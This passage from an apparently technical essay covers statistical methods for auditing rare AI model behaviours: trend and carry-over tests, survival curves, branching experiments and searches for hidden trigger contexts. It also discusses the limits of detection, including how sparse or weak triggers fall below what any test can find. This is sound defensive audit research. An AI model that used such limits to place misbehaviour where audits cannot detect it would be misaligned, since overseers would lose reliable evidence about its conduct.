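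Splitting the conversations in the middle works well here because the rate changes there. An auditor who doesn't know when a change might occur can use the Cochran–Armitage test for a linear trend, which weights each occurrence by its turn number. This test needs about a third more turns than the comparison of halves to detect the sudden step in the drift case. If the rate climbed steadily, the comparison of halves would need about a third more turns than the linear test. Both could miss a rate that rises and then falls. A chi-square test that gives each of the 20 turns its own rate can detect any pattern of change, but it needs about 2.6 times as many turns as a test designed for the pattern that occurs.

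Carry-over can make a trend test misleading. In the carry-over case, the rate is 2% at every turn, yet comparing the first and second halves of each conversation as if turns were independent gives a false alarm about 10% of the time. Clustered standard errors, calculated from the difference between the two halves of each conversation, bring this back to about 5%.

Conversations of unequal length can cause a different error, in which the overall rate changes even though the rate within each conversation is constant. Suppose half of the conversations have a rate of 1% and end after ten turns, and the other half have a rate of 3% and end after twenty. The overall rate would be 2% in the first ten turns and 3% in turns 11 to 20. Comparing early and late turns only within the twenty-turn conversations avoids this error.

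### Occurrences in a row

A trend test can barely detect carry-over, because carry-over makes occurrences cluster in neighbouring turns without changing how many there are at each turn position. The carry-over case has 9,500 pairs of neighbouring turns, and the behaviour occurs at a rate of 0.02 per turn. If turns were independent, it would occur at both turns of a pair 9,500 × 0.02² = 3.8 times on average. With carry-over, the probability of the behaviour rises to 0.216 at a turn that follows an occurrence, so the expected number is 9,500 × 0.02 × 0.216 = 41.

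Two standard tests use this difference. The runs test counts unbroken stretches of the same outcome. Two hundred occurrences form about 196 runs if the turns are independent and about 159 in the carry-over case. The other test compares the rate after an occurrence (41 of 190 turns) with the rate after a clean turn (149 of 9,310), using Fisher's exact test or a similar test. The second is easier to report because it gives the size of the effect, but both depend almost entirely on the number of adjacent pairs.

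An auditor who raises an alarm at eight or more adjacent pairs has a false-alarm rate of about 4% and will almost certainly detect the carry-over. If the auditor already knew the rate was 2%, about 46 conversations and an alarm at two or more pairs would give 80% power. The opposite effect, in which an occurrence makes the behaviour less likely at the next turn, is much harder to detect. Even with 500 conversations, independent turns would produce no adjacent pairs about 2% of the time, so the effect would stand out only if it prevented nearly all adjacent pairs.

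Adjacent pairs can also occur because conversations have different rates, even if no turn affects any other. Suppose the trigger is a phrase in the system instructions, present throughout 50 conversations and absent from the other 450. The expected number of adjacent pairs is then 12, and the rule of flagging eight or more raises a false alarm about 90% of the time.

To remove this effect, the auditor can shuffle the order of the outcomes within each conversation, which leaves the number of occurrences unchanged. If a conversation of 20 turns has m occurrences in random order, the expected number of adjacent pairs is m(m − 1)/20. In the version with the trigger in 50 conversations, these expected numbers add up to 12 over the whole audit, the same as the expected number in the real data. In the carry-over case, they add up to only 8, compared with 41 in the real data. Shuffling reduces the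 amount of usable data, because conversations with fewer than two occurrences contribute nothing. In the carry-over case, only about 44 of the 500 conversations have two or more.

| Test on all 500 conversations | Drift case | Carry-over case | Trigger in 50 whole conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half against second half, allowing for clustering | over 99% | 5% | 5% |
| Eight or more adjacent pairs | 10% | over 99% | 90% |
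| Adjacent pairs against shuffles within each conversation | about 10% | over 99% | at most 5% |

### Lessons from basketball

A well-studied question about serial dependence is whether basketball players have a "hot hand", meaning they are more likely to score after scoring. In 1985, Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky had 26 Cornell University players shoot from distances at which they scored about half the time. They found no reliable evidence of a hot hand and concluded that the common belief in it was an illusion. This was the consensus for three decades, until Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo pointed out a bias in the calculation.

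The bias appears even with three tosses of a fair coin. For each possible sequence, consider the share of heads among the tosses that immediately follow a head:

| Sequence | Tosses after a head | Heads among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| THH | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| TTH or TTT | 0 | – | undefined |

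The average of the six defined shares is 42%, even though the tosses are independent. This happens because HHH contains two heads that follow a head and HTH contains none, but both sequences count equally in the average. Pooling all the tosses that follow a head gives four heads out of eight, the correct 50%.

In an audit of rare behaviour, the bias is large relative to the rate. Suppose every turn had an independent 2% chance of the behaviour. If the auditor calculated the rate after an occurrence in each 20-turn conversation and then averaged those rates, the average would be about 1.1%. It would be too low because most conversations with any occurrences have exactly one, so their rate after an occurrence is zero. Pooling turns across conversations removes the bias but mixes conversations with different rates, and those differences can look like carry-over, as with the trigger.

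Ritzwoller and Romano (2021), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, recommend permutation tests, which recompute the statistic after shuffling each player's hits and misses. Every shuffle has the same number of hits as the real sequence, and therefore the same bias, so the bias cancels out of the comparison. They prove that only permutation tests have exactly the intended false-alarm rate at every level of player accuracy. Subtracting the statistic's average over the shuffles from the observed difference also gives a corrected estimate.

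They also calculate what happens when an analyst looks only at shots after longer streaks. The figures below are for a player who takes 100 shots and scores half of them at random. The difference is the share scored after a streak of hits minus the share scored after an equally long streak of misses.

| Length of streak | Average difference with no hot hand | False-alarm rate of an uncorrected 5% test | Shots needed, relative to a streak of one |
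|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 points | 3.9% | 1 |
| 2 | −3.2 points | 2.9% | 2 |
| 3 | −8.0 points | 2.0% | 4 |
| 4 | −17.7 points | 1.0% | 8 |

The last column follows from their power formulas. It doubles at each step because only half as many shots follow each longer streak. The numbers are the same whether the hot hand begins after a single hit or only after a streak of the length tested. But if it begins after three hits, a test that uses only the previous shot needs sixteen times the baseline, four times as many shots as a test that uses three-hit streaks. Long streaks are impractical for testing rare behaviour, because at an independent rate of 2%, only one turn in 2,500 would follow two occurrences in a row.

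### Why the experiments were too small

To judge the basketball experiments, Ritzwoller and Romano needed a plausible size for the hot hand. They assumed that half of the players are streaky, and that a streaky player scores 53.8% of the time after a hit and 46.2% after a miss. The change of 3.8 points is half the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of shooting accuracy among professionals in the NBA, the main American league. Ritzwoller and Romano consider this a generous assumption. If a fraction ζ of players are streaky and their accuracy changes by ε, the total number of shots needed for a one-sided 5% test with 80% power is approximately

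N = [(1.645 + 0.84) / (2ζε)]²

This gives about 4,300 shots. If the change occurs only after three hits or three misses, the number rises to about 17,000.

| Experiment | Players | Shots |
|---|---|---|
| Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky | 26 | 2,515 |
| Former college players, 1979 | 6 | 3,240 |
| NBA three-point contest | 34 | about 5,600 |
| Spanish semi-professionals | 10 | 8,400 |

The two largest of the four could probably detect an effect of the previous shot, but none could reliably detect an effect that begins after three shots. By the same formula, the 1985 experiment had about 60% power to detect the first effect and 24% to detect the second. Its failure to find streaks was therefore weak evidence that players don't have them.

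The evidence that basketball players have hot hands is fragile. Permutation tests on all 26 Cornell players gave p-values between 0.4% and 4.2% for streaks of two and three shots. But much of this evidence came from one player, who at one point missed 15 of 18 shots and then scored 16 in a row. Without him, only one of eight joint tests was significant. Auditors could run the same check by removing the conversation with the most adjacent occurrences of the behaviour and repeating the test.

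The sample-size formula doesn't apply directly to rare behaviour. In the carry-over case, where the difference is 20 points, it gives about 155 turns. At a rate of 2%, these would contain about three occurrences, far too few for the normal approximation the formula relies on. The earlier estimate of about 920 turns, based on counting adjacent pairs, is more realistic.

### Failures that follow failures

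*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows why the method of averaging matters. The benchmark tested ten language models in 150 dialogues in which a simulated user kept changing topics and instructions. A dialogue ended when the model had failed three times in a row. GPT-5 followed all its instructions on 72.9% of turns, but its "recovery" score was only 29.1%. This score is the share of failures followed immediately by a success, calculated for each dialogue and then averaged.

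Part of the gap is an artefact, because every dialogue ends in three failures and short dialogues, which have few recoveries, count as much as long ones. If GPT-5 had failed independently at 27.1% of turns, its recovery score would have been about 61%, not 72.9%. Its dialogues would also have lasted about 68 turns on average, but the actual average was 19. So the failures seem to cluster strongly. This doesn't show that one failure causes the next, since some dialogues may have been harder than others, and the accumulating instructions may have made later turns harder.

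### Hazard and survival curves

Sometimes only the first occurrence matters, for instance because it does the damage or ends the conversation. The hazard h(t) is the probability that the behaviour first occurs at turn t, if it hasn't occurred before. The survival curve S(t) is the probability that a conversation is still clean after turn t:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the curve from conversations of different lengths. If 400 conversations reach turn 5 without the behaviour, and it occurs in eight of them at that turn, the estimated hazard for that turn is 2%. A conversation that ends without the behaviour counts up to its last turn and then drops out, which is called censoring. The method assumes that conversations end for reasons unrelated to the risk of the behaviour. If users tended to leave just before it would have occurred, the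 estimated hazard would be too low.

| Case | Hazard at turn 1 | At turn 10 | At turn 20 | Still clean after turn 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform rate of 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 66.8% |
| Drift | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 66.7% |
| Carry-over | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 72.1% |
| Trigger in 50 whole conversations | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 74.6% |

Distinguishing drift from a uniform rate requires the shape of the survival curve, not just the final survival figure. But a falling hazard doesn't necessarily mean that the model is becoming more careful. In the last row, the hazard falls by almost half over the conversation, even though it is constant at 11% in every conversation with the trigger and 1% in every other conversation. Conversations with the trigger tend to fail early and drop out of the calculation, so their share of the clean conversations falls from 10% at the first turn to about 1.4%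 at the last. Statisticians call this kind of hidden difference in risk "frailty".

If conversations continue after the first occurrence, the auditor can check for this by plotting the ordinary rate at each turn, including turns after an occurrence. With the trigger, that rate stays at 2%. If conversations end at the first occurrence, the auditor can't run this check, and a falling hazard could come from real improvement, hidden differences, or both.

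### Survival studies of consistency

Several studies since 2025 have applied these methods to language models, though the largest ones measure consistency rather than misconduct. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the Stanford marshmallow test, which offers a child one treat now or two later. At each of 20 steps, the model could wait or "eat" and end the run. The study covered eight models and 84,540 runs, with 64 combinations of conditions. The conditions included whether the model could see what others did and whether the prompt gave it a persona, such as a child or someone who craves marshmallows.

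Pooled across models, the hazard was 6.2% at the first step. It then averaged about 0.7% per step, estimated from the 82.4% of runs that reached the end. The hazard was nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, spiked early for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and rose a second time in the last six steps for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small.

The pooled spike results at least partly from mixing personas with different odds of eating. Compared with an adult persona, a child persona multiplied the odds by 8.65 and a senior persona by 5.6. When Bogdanov and colleagues removed the personas, the early spike shrank and the hazard became flatter. They also describe a clear example of selection, in which the average number of peers that surviving models had seen eat sometimes fell over time. That number cannot fall within a single run. The average fell because models that had seen many peers eat were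 more likely to eat too and leave the sample.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, studied how long nine models kept to a correct answer under pressure. They used 700 questions and kept only the conversations in which the model's first answer was right. They then challenged that answer up to eight times, for example by appealing to an expert or to consensus, and counted the conversation as failed at the first wrong answer. The data covered 36,951 turns. In the test set, 88 of 140 conversations failed within eight rounds. A constant hazard of about 12% per round would give the same proportion.

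A sudden change in meaning from one user message to the next greatly increased the hazard of failure, with an estimated hazard ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. A large total change over the conversation seemed to protect the model. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt as a conversation changes, but selection could also explain the result, since only conversations that survive many rounds can accumulate much change. They found the same protective effect with two kinds of survival model, but both used the same surviving conversations, so the agreement doesn't rule out selection. The paper also describes conversations in the top quarter for total change as failing sooner, after a median of 4.2 rounds, which is hard to reconcile with a protective effect.

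The form of the survival model also affected how accurate its predictions were. The Cox model, the standard choice in medicine, assumes that each factor multiplies the hazard by the same amount at every turn. A check showed that sudden changes in meaning violated this assumption. The model's predictions had an average squared error of 0.34, worse than the 0.25 that a constant guess of 50% would score. Models in which each factor stretches or shrinks the time to failure scored about 0.18. One of these models raised an alert before failure in 76% of the conversations that failed, and raised false alerts in 19% of those that didn't.

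These studies show that the hazard can vary a lot with the turn and the model, but they don't estimate how often a model deceives people or exceeds its instructions late in a conversation. They measured eating a marshmallow early and giving in to pushback, and neither is misaligned. The marshmallow rules explicitly allowed the model to eat, and a model may abandon a correct answer because it is unsure.

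### Survival studies of harmful answers

Studies of harmful answers come closer to what a propensity audit measures. *TAF-MED* (2026) examined 4,000 conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves. Of the 2,915 that began with a safe answer, 1,565 (53.7%) turned unsafe at the first follow-up. Of those that remained safe, 224 (16.6%) turned unsafe later. The hazard fell steeply, but this could easily be because the more vulnerable conversations had already turned unsafe. The share of initially safe conversations that later turned unsafe ranged from 24.4% for one model to 96.2% for another, so pooling the models mixes very different risks.

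The wording of the follow-up also mattered. Among conversations that began safely, questions comparing the user with other people led to unsafe answers 79.9% of the time, while questions about obtaining a drug did so 21.5% of the time. A survival curve also doesn't show when conversations become safe again. Of the 2,521 conversations that were unsafe at the second turn, 495 were safe at the third.

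*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) used a Kaplan–Meier curve to compare models that handle both images and text before and after safety training. A dialogue failed at the first of its ten turns where the safety score fell below 2, on a scale from −3 to 3. The trained models stayed safe for longer. On some test sets, more than half of the original models' dialogues had failed by the end. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) tested three open-weight models on two harmful objectives. The share of safe responses was high at the first turn but fell to as low as 15% in longer conversations.

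In these tests, the user keeps pressing, so a rising rate of harm may reflect the pressure rather than the length of the conversation. Longer conversations are not always riskier. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) reports unsafe answers in 14.7% of 617 single-turn conversations and 5.2% of 655 multi-turn ones. The multi-turn rate was lower whether or not the user's description of the treatment matched the medical evidence.

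### Two processes with the same logs

If conversations in a log with one occurrence of a behaviour are more likely to have another, the first occurrence may have changed the model's later behaviour, or some conversations may have had a higher rate from the start. The Pólya urn, a standard example in probability, shows that these explanations can be impossible to separate.

An urn contains a red balls and b black ones. At each turn, somebody draws a ball at random and returns it with one more of the same colour. If red stands for the behaviour, every occurrence makes the next one more likely. After s occurrences in n turns, the probability of another is

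(a + s) / (a + b + n)

The values of a and b don't have to be whole numbers. With a = 0.4 and b = 19.6, the behaviour has a 2% chance of occurring at the first turn. At the second turn, the chance is 6.7% if the behaviour occurred at the first and 1.9% if it didn't.

The probability of an occurrence followed by a clean turn is (0.4/20) × (19.6/21), and the probability of the reverse order is (19.6/20) × (0.4/21). These are equal. In general, the probability of a particular sequence with s occurrences in n turns is

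[a(a + 1)…(a + s − 1) × b(b + 1)…(b + n − s − 1)] / [(a + b)(a + b + 1)…(a + b + n − 1)]

which depends on the number of occurrences but not on their order.

Now suppose a model is unaffected by its history. Each conversation has a fixed rate p, drawn at the start from a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and every turn is independent given that rate. The probability of the same sequence is the average of pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ over the beta distribution, which is exactly the formula above. With a = 0.4 and b = 19.6, the average rate is 2%, but half of the conversations have a rate below about 0.7% and a few have much higher ones.

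One occurrence more than triples the risk at the next turn in the urn model, whereas in the mixture model it has no effect on later turns and is only evidence that the conversation probably had a high rate already. Both models assign the same probability to every possible set of logs, so no statistical test can distinguish them using outcomes alone, even with millions of conversations. A permutation test that shuffles outcomes within conversations flags dependence at most 5% of the time, even though the urn depends strongly on its history, because every order is equally likely.

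In the carry-over case, the order of turns does matter. The behaviour rate in each turn depends only on the previous turn, so occurrences cluster more than any mixture of fixed rates would allow, and the permutation test detects this. But a significant result doesn't establish that one occurrence caused the next. A user might spend several turns in a row on a risky subject and then move on. Occurrences would cluster in those turns even if the model's earlier answers had no effect on its later ones.

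### Changing the history by experiment

An auditor can control what a model's conversation history contains, and so can test the effect of an earlier turn with a branching experiment. The auditor takes a saved conversation and makes two versions that differ in one of the model's answers, which shows the behaviour in one version but not in the other. The next user message is the same in both. The auditor then samples many continuations of each version and compares how often the behaviour occurs.

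This distinguishes the urn from the mixture. If the conversation has a fixed rate determined by the rest of its context, both versions will have the same rate. If each occurrence makes later ones more likely, as in the urn, the rates at the second turn will be 6.7% and 1.9%, and about 285 continuations of each version will give 80% power. The carry-over case, with rates of 21.6% and 1.6%, needs about 40 continuations of each version by the usual formula, or slightly more with Fisher's test. Spreading the continuations over many saved conversations guards against a result that holds for only one of them.

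An edited history may look unnatural, and the model may react to that instead of to the behaviour. A slower method avoids this problem by having the model write all the versions. The auditor stops a conversation before some turn and samples the model's answer many times from exactly the same context. Because the context is identical, chance alone decides which samples show the behaviour, as in a randomised trial. The auditor then continues the conversation from both kinds of answer and compares what follows. If the behaviour occurs at a rate of 2%, the auditor needs about 2,000 samples to get 40 that show it. The two kinds of answer may also differ in length or tone, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole answer, not just the behaviour.

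Keeping the next user message the same across conditions isolates the model's reaction to its own earlier answer. Letting a simulated user reply freely is more realistic but harder to interpret, because the result also includes the effect of the user's reaction. For instance, an angry user might make the model more careful even if its own earlier answer had no effect.

Testing for drift requires a different experiment, because later turns usually contain different questions as well as a longer history. The auditor can ask the same question after one harmless turn and after fifteen, and compare the rates. The harmless turns need some variety, because their content can also affect the results, as irrelevant material did in the AISI experiment.

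Trying every possible history quickly becomes impractical. With four user messages to choose from at each turn, there are 1,024 paths after five turns and about a million after ten. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* therefore expanded every branch only for short conversations and sampled individual paths through longer ones. An auditor who suspects a particular cause can avoid most of this work by branching only at the turns where that cause appears.

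## Searching for contexts nobody has named

An auditor who doesn't know what the trigger might be can still test whether the behaviour rate is abnormal in some context. Identifying the affected contexts is much harder. In the trigger case, suppose the auditor samples 1,000 contexts ten times each, and 100 of those contexts contain the trigger. A test that counts pairs of occurrences in the same context detects an abnormal rate in over 99% of audits. But testing each context separately, with the usual correction for running 1,000 tests, identifies only about two of the 100.

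### Testing each context separately

Suppose the auditor tests every context against the expected rate of 2%. The p-value for a context is the probability that it would show at least as many occurrences as it did if its true rate were 2%.

| Occurrences in ten responses | p-value | Expected contexts if every rate is 2% | Expected among the 100 with the trigger | Expected among the other 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
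| Two or more | 1.6% | 16 | 30 | 3.8 |
| Three or more | 0.086% | 0.9 | 8.8 | 0.1 |
| Four or more | 0.003% | 0.03 | 1.8 | below 0.01 |

At the usual 5% level, two occurrences are enough to flag a context, so an audit of a model with a uniform rate would flag about 16 contexts by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.005% here, so only contexts with four or more occurrences are flagged. This keeps the chance of any false flag below 5%, but the audit then finds an average of 1.8 of the 100 triggered contexts.

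Benjamini and Hochberg's method has the looser goal of limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of reports that are false, to a chosen level q. The auditor sorts the N p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most qk/N, and reports those k contexts. With q = 10%, contexts with three occurrences pass if at least nine contexts have three or more. In about 54% of audits this happens, and the auditor reports about 11 contexts, nearly all of them triggered. In the other audits, the auditor usually reports one or two. With q = 5%, the method would need 18 such contexts, so it almost always gives the same result as Bonferroni.

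The bigger obstacle is the small number of responses per context. With ten responses each, 31% of triggered contexts show no occurrences of the behaviour and another 39% show exactly one. About 82 of the 900 normal contexts also show exactly one, and no correction can distinguish them from triggered contexts with the same count.

A second round of sampling helps more than a more sophisticated correction. The auditor could take the 34 or so contexts with two or more occurrences and sample 100 new responses to each, or 3,400 in total. After a Bonferroni correction for 34 tests, a context needs eight occurrences in 100 to count as abnormal, and 87% of the triggered contexts in this group would reach that threshold. The audit would then identify about 26 of the 100 triggered contexts. The auditor has to leave the first ten responses to each context out of the second test, because the contexts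 were selected for their high counts in those responses.

### Three joint tests

The pair count is a sum-of-squares statistic, so every context contributes to it, and contexts with several occurrences contribute most. A simple alternative is the maximum number of occurrences in any one context. Raising an alarm when this maximum is four or more gives a false-alarm rate of 3%.

A third statistic, higher criticism, looks for an excess of small p-values without deciding in advance how small they should be. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, trace it to a story by the statistician John Tukey. A young scientist runs 250 tests and is pleased that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing the number of significant results itself:

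HC(α) = √N × (share of p-values at or below α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

With N = 250 and α = 5%, the scientist's score is about −0.4, below Tukey's minimum of 2. Donoho and Jin calculate the score for every α up to a limit, usually one half, and take the highest.

With ten responses per context, only a few p-values are possible, so the auditor has only a few scores to compare. For example, four contexts with three or more occurrences give a score of 3.4, because a uniform rate would produce 0.86 such contexts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.93. Shuffling the 200 occurrences among the responses shows that a cut-off of 2.4 gives a false-alarm rate of about 4%. With this cut-off, the auditor raises an alarm if at least one context has four or more occurrences, at least four have three or more, or at least 26 have two or more.

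The table compares the approximate power of the three tests on 1,000 contexts with an average rate of 2%.

| Rates | Pair count | Maximum | Higher criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% in 100 contexts, 1% in the rest | over 99% | 83% | over 99% |
| 50% in one context, 1.95% in the rest | 60% | 83% | 84% |
| 3% in half of the contexts, 1% in the rest | 25% | 7% | 15% |

The maximum works well for a single strong trigger but badly for small differences spread over many contexts. The pair count has the opposite strengths. Higher criticism is close to the better of the two in the first two rows, so it seems a sensible choice for an auditor who doesn't know what pattern to expect.

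Published cut-offs for higher criticism don't suit an audit like this one. Donoho and Jin's simulations give a 5% cut-off of 4.77 for 1,000 tests, but they assume p-values that can take any value between zero and one. Donoho and Jin often recommend a modified version that ignores scores at p-values below 1/N, where the statistic behaves erratically. In this audit, the modified version would use only two counts, the number of contexts with at least one occurrence and the number with at least two, and it would almost always miss the single context with a rate of 50%.

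*Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) points out that the method also requires the auditor to know how normal contexts behave. If every context had a rate of 3%, p-values calculated for a rate of 2% would be too small and could cause a false alarm. Setting the cut-off by shuffling the audit's own occurrences avoids this. Correlated contexts, such as prompts written from one template, are another problem. Donoho and Jin describe a version of the method for correlated data. According to *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019), the related Berk–Jones statistic appears to perform better in samples of realistic size.

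### When no joint test works

An auditor can sometimes be confident that some contexts are affected without being able to tell which ones. In an example from Donoho and Jin, there are a million test scores, one per context. Normal contexts have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while 1,000 affected contexts have mean 2. In their simulations, higher criticism clearly distinguished this mixture from a million normal scores. About 1,350 normal contexts and 159 affected ones would score above 3, a total more than four standard deviations above what a million normal contexts would produce on average. But about nine in ten of the contexts above 3 are normal, and most of the affected ones score below 3.

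If affected contexts are fewer or weaker, even detection becomes impossible. The standard theory writes the share of affected contexts as N^(−β), with β between ½ and 1, and the average score of an affected context as √(2r·log N). The detection boundary is

- r = β − ½, if β is at most ¾;
- r = (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is larger.

Below the boundary, any test's false-alarm and miss rates add up to nearly 100% when N is very large, which is no better than raising alarms at random. Under the formula, a single affected context among 1,000 must average about 3.7 standard deviations above normal to be detectable, but if ten are affected, they need to average only about 1.5 each. These figures are rough guides because the theory describes the limit of very large N.

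*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, Donoho and Jin's original 2004 paper, proved that higher criticism works everywhere above the boundary without using information about how many contexts are affected or how strongly. The maximum works everywhere above the boundary only when β is at least ¾, which for 1,000 contexts means about six affected contexts or fewer. The trigger case, with 100 affected contexts, is outside the range of these formulas. With so many affected, statistics that add up evidence across contexts do well, as the pair count did.

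Counts of a rare behaviour don't follow a normal distribution, so the boundary for an audit will differ somewhat. Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, derived a formula for the boundary under much more general distributions and found that higher criticism is still optimal under mild conditions.

### Searching among properties

Contexts usually have features in common, and searching among features can be far more powerful than searching among single contexts. If the trigger is a phrase, the auditor can compare all the responses to contexts with the phrase to all those without it, provided the phrase is on the list of candidates. In the trigger case, the difference between 11% of 1,000 responses and 1% of 9,000 is about 21 standard errors, while a Bonferroni correction for a million candidate phrases requires only about 5.5. Searching a thousand candidates takes about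 three times as many responses as testing a single one, and searching a million takes about five times as many.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, developed JANUS, a procedure for such searches. They studied wrong answers rather than misbehaviour, but the statistics are the same. The auditor starts with a list of yes/no properties of the test questions, such as whether a question is long, and randomly splits the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property, the auditor calculates the difference in error rate between discovery questions that have it and those that don't.

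To see how large a difference chance can produce, the auditor makes decoys. A decoy is a copy of a real property whose yes and no labels have been shuffled among the questions, so that any connection with the errors is accidental. Suppose there are L real properties and K decoys, and that R of the real properties and D of the decoys show a difference of at least t. The estimated share of false findings at threshold t is then

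(L/K) × D / R

The auditor uses the smallest threshold at which this estimate is 10% or less. A property that passes must then show a difference of at least ten percentage points in the same direction on the holdout set.

The holdout set matters because picking the largest of many differences exaggerates it. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, a public benchmark of long documents, 20 of 34 properties had differences of at least ten points in the discovery set. Only one of those 20 was significant at the 5% level in an ordinary test, and its difference shrank from 36 points to 5 on the holdout set.

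Repantis and colleagues tried JANUS on three sets of questions answered by Claude Haiku 4.5. In the set they built themselves, the model had to find a code in linked tables. It made errors on 65% of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed this property and five more, four of which also involved long chains. It confirmed no properties on LongBench v2 or on MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that require several facts.

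They then used simulation to measure how often the procedure goes wrong. To measure false reports, they shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained. To measure power, they built one real difference into simulated data, starting from an error rate of 40%.

| | Linked tables | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 160 | 150 | 115 |
| Chance of any false report, JANUS | 3.3% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
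| Chance of any false report, Benjamini–Hochberg with the same holdout rule | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Power for a difference of 5 points | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Power for a difference of 10 points | 3.3% | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Power for a difference of 15 points | 8.7% | 9.7% | 3.8% |

On the LongBench settings, JANUS was more likely to report a false finding when no real difference existed than to confirm a real difference of 15 points. This comparison is approximate because the two simulations used different data. Power reached 80% only at differences of about 36 points for the first two sets and 46 for LongBench. The lack of findings on the public benchmarks is therefore very weak evidence that the model's errors have no pattern, as Repantis and colleagues acknowledge.

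The main reason is the small number of questions. Even a single planned comparison between error rates of 40% and 50% needs about 390 responses per group to reach 80% power, and JANUS had at most 80 questions in each half of the data. More decoys would reduce the false reports. On LongBench, raising the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 cut the chance of a false report from 8.4% to 3.7%.

The decoys had no clear advantage over standard methods. On the linked tables, Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% selected the same six properties. A stricter method, max-T, selected three. It shuffles the errors many times, records the largest difference for any property after each shuffle, and accepts only observed differences that exceed 95% of those maxima. Neither JANUS nor its holdout rule guarantees a limit on the false discovery rate. Benjamini–Hochberg or max-T seems better for an auditor with a fixed list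 of properties.

The ten-point minimum would also be a poor fit for a propensity audit. A feature that raised the rate of deception from 1% to 5% would rarely meet the minimum, and would meet it even less often with more data. The auditor should set the minimum according to how harmful the behaviour is.

### Limits on detecting a partial mixture

Research on benchmark contamination gives a limit that applies to every possible test. A benchmark is contaminated if some of its questions were in the model's training data, which can inflate the model's score. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) analyses a benchmark in which an unknown fraction α of the questions is contaminated. The auditor knows how the model responds to clean questions but not which questions are clean. An auditor searching for unnamed contexts has the same problem, with contexts that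 contain a trigger in place of contaminated questions.

The limit depends on how differently the model responds to the two kinds of question. If P₀(y) is the probability of outcome y for a clean question and P₁(y) the probability for a contaminated one, Shihab and colleagues define the separability ρ by

ρ² = Σ (P₁(y) − P₀(y))² / P₀(y)

For a test with significance level s on m questions, they prove that

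power ≤ s + ½√((1 + α²ρ²)^m − 1)

When the effect is weak, whether a test can detect it depends on the product αρ√m. If this product is much smaller than 1, no test does much better than chance. If the affected fraction is halved, the auditor therefore needs to sample four times as many questions to keep the product the same.

Suppose that in the running audit, normal contexts have a rate of 2% and ten of the 1,000 contexts have a rate of 6%. With ten responses per context, ρ² is 1.19 and the second term of the bound is about 18%. A test at the 5% level then has at most 23% power, whatever statistic it uses.

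In this formula, m counts questions, not responses. Shihab and colleagues treat all the responses to one question as a single joint outcome, because a question is either contaminated or clean, and asking it again doesn't change that. An auditor who samples 50 questions 20 times each has 1,000 responses but has tested only 50 questions. If 2% of the benchmark is contaminated, there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 questions is contaminated.

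Repeats make each question's outcome more informative. In the example, ten responses per question raise ρ from 0.29 to 1.09. An auditor who used the higher value of ρ and also counted all 10,000 responses as separate questions would count the benefit of repeats twice and overestimate αρ√m by a factor of about three.

Shihab and colleagues also tested a formula for planning such audits. An auditor usually reduces each outcome to a score, and the formula replaces ρ with the score's efficacy e, the difference between its averages on contaminated and clean questions divided by its standard deviation on clean ones. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of questions needed is approximately

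m = [(1.645 + 0.84) / (αe)]²

If e is 1, the auditor needs about 620 questions to detect contamination of 10% and about 15,400 to detect 2%.

The formula failed when the effect was strong and it therefore prescribed only a few dozen questions. The researchers continued training small language models on half of a set of texts and then tried to detect the exposure. In all nine combinations of model and text that passed a check for matched texts, the prescribed number of questions gave between 1% and 74% power, below the intended 80%. The efficacy estimates held up fairly well on new data, so the shortfall probably came from the normal approximation, which is poor in small samples. Simulating the actual test on calibration data gave better plans, which reached 78.5% to 92% power in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, the simulation found no adequate sample size. Auditors of rare behaviour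 should probably simulate too, since their counts are even further from normal.

The check for matched texts is also worth copying. In an earlier experiment, the exposed and unexposed texts came from different collections, and a classifier given only the texts could tell them apart almost perfectly. A difference in the model's responses could therefore have come from the subject matter rather than exposure, just as a difference between coding and chat can be mistaken for the effect of a tool.

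### Forecasting from the tail

Another approach uses the worst contexts in the audit to predict how bad the worst contexts in a much larger deployment will be. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from each query's behaviour rate, which they call its elicitation probability. A query that produced a safe answer in the audit may still produce a harmful one once in 10,000 attempts. Among 100,000 different queries, a few may produce harmful answers much more often.

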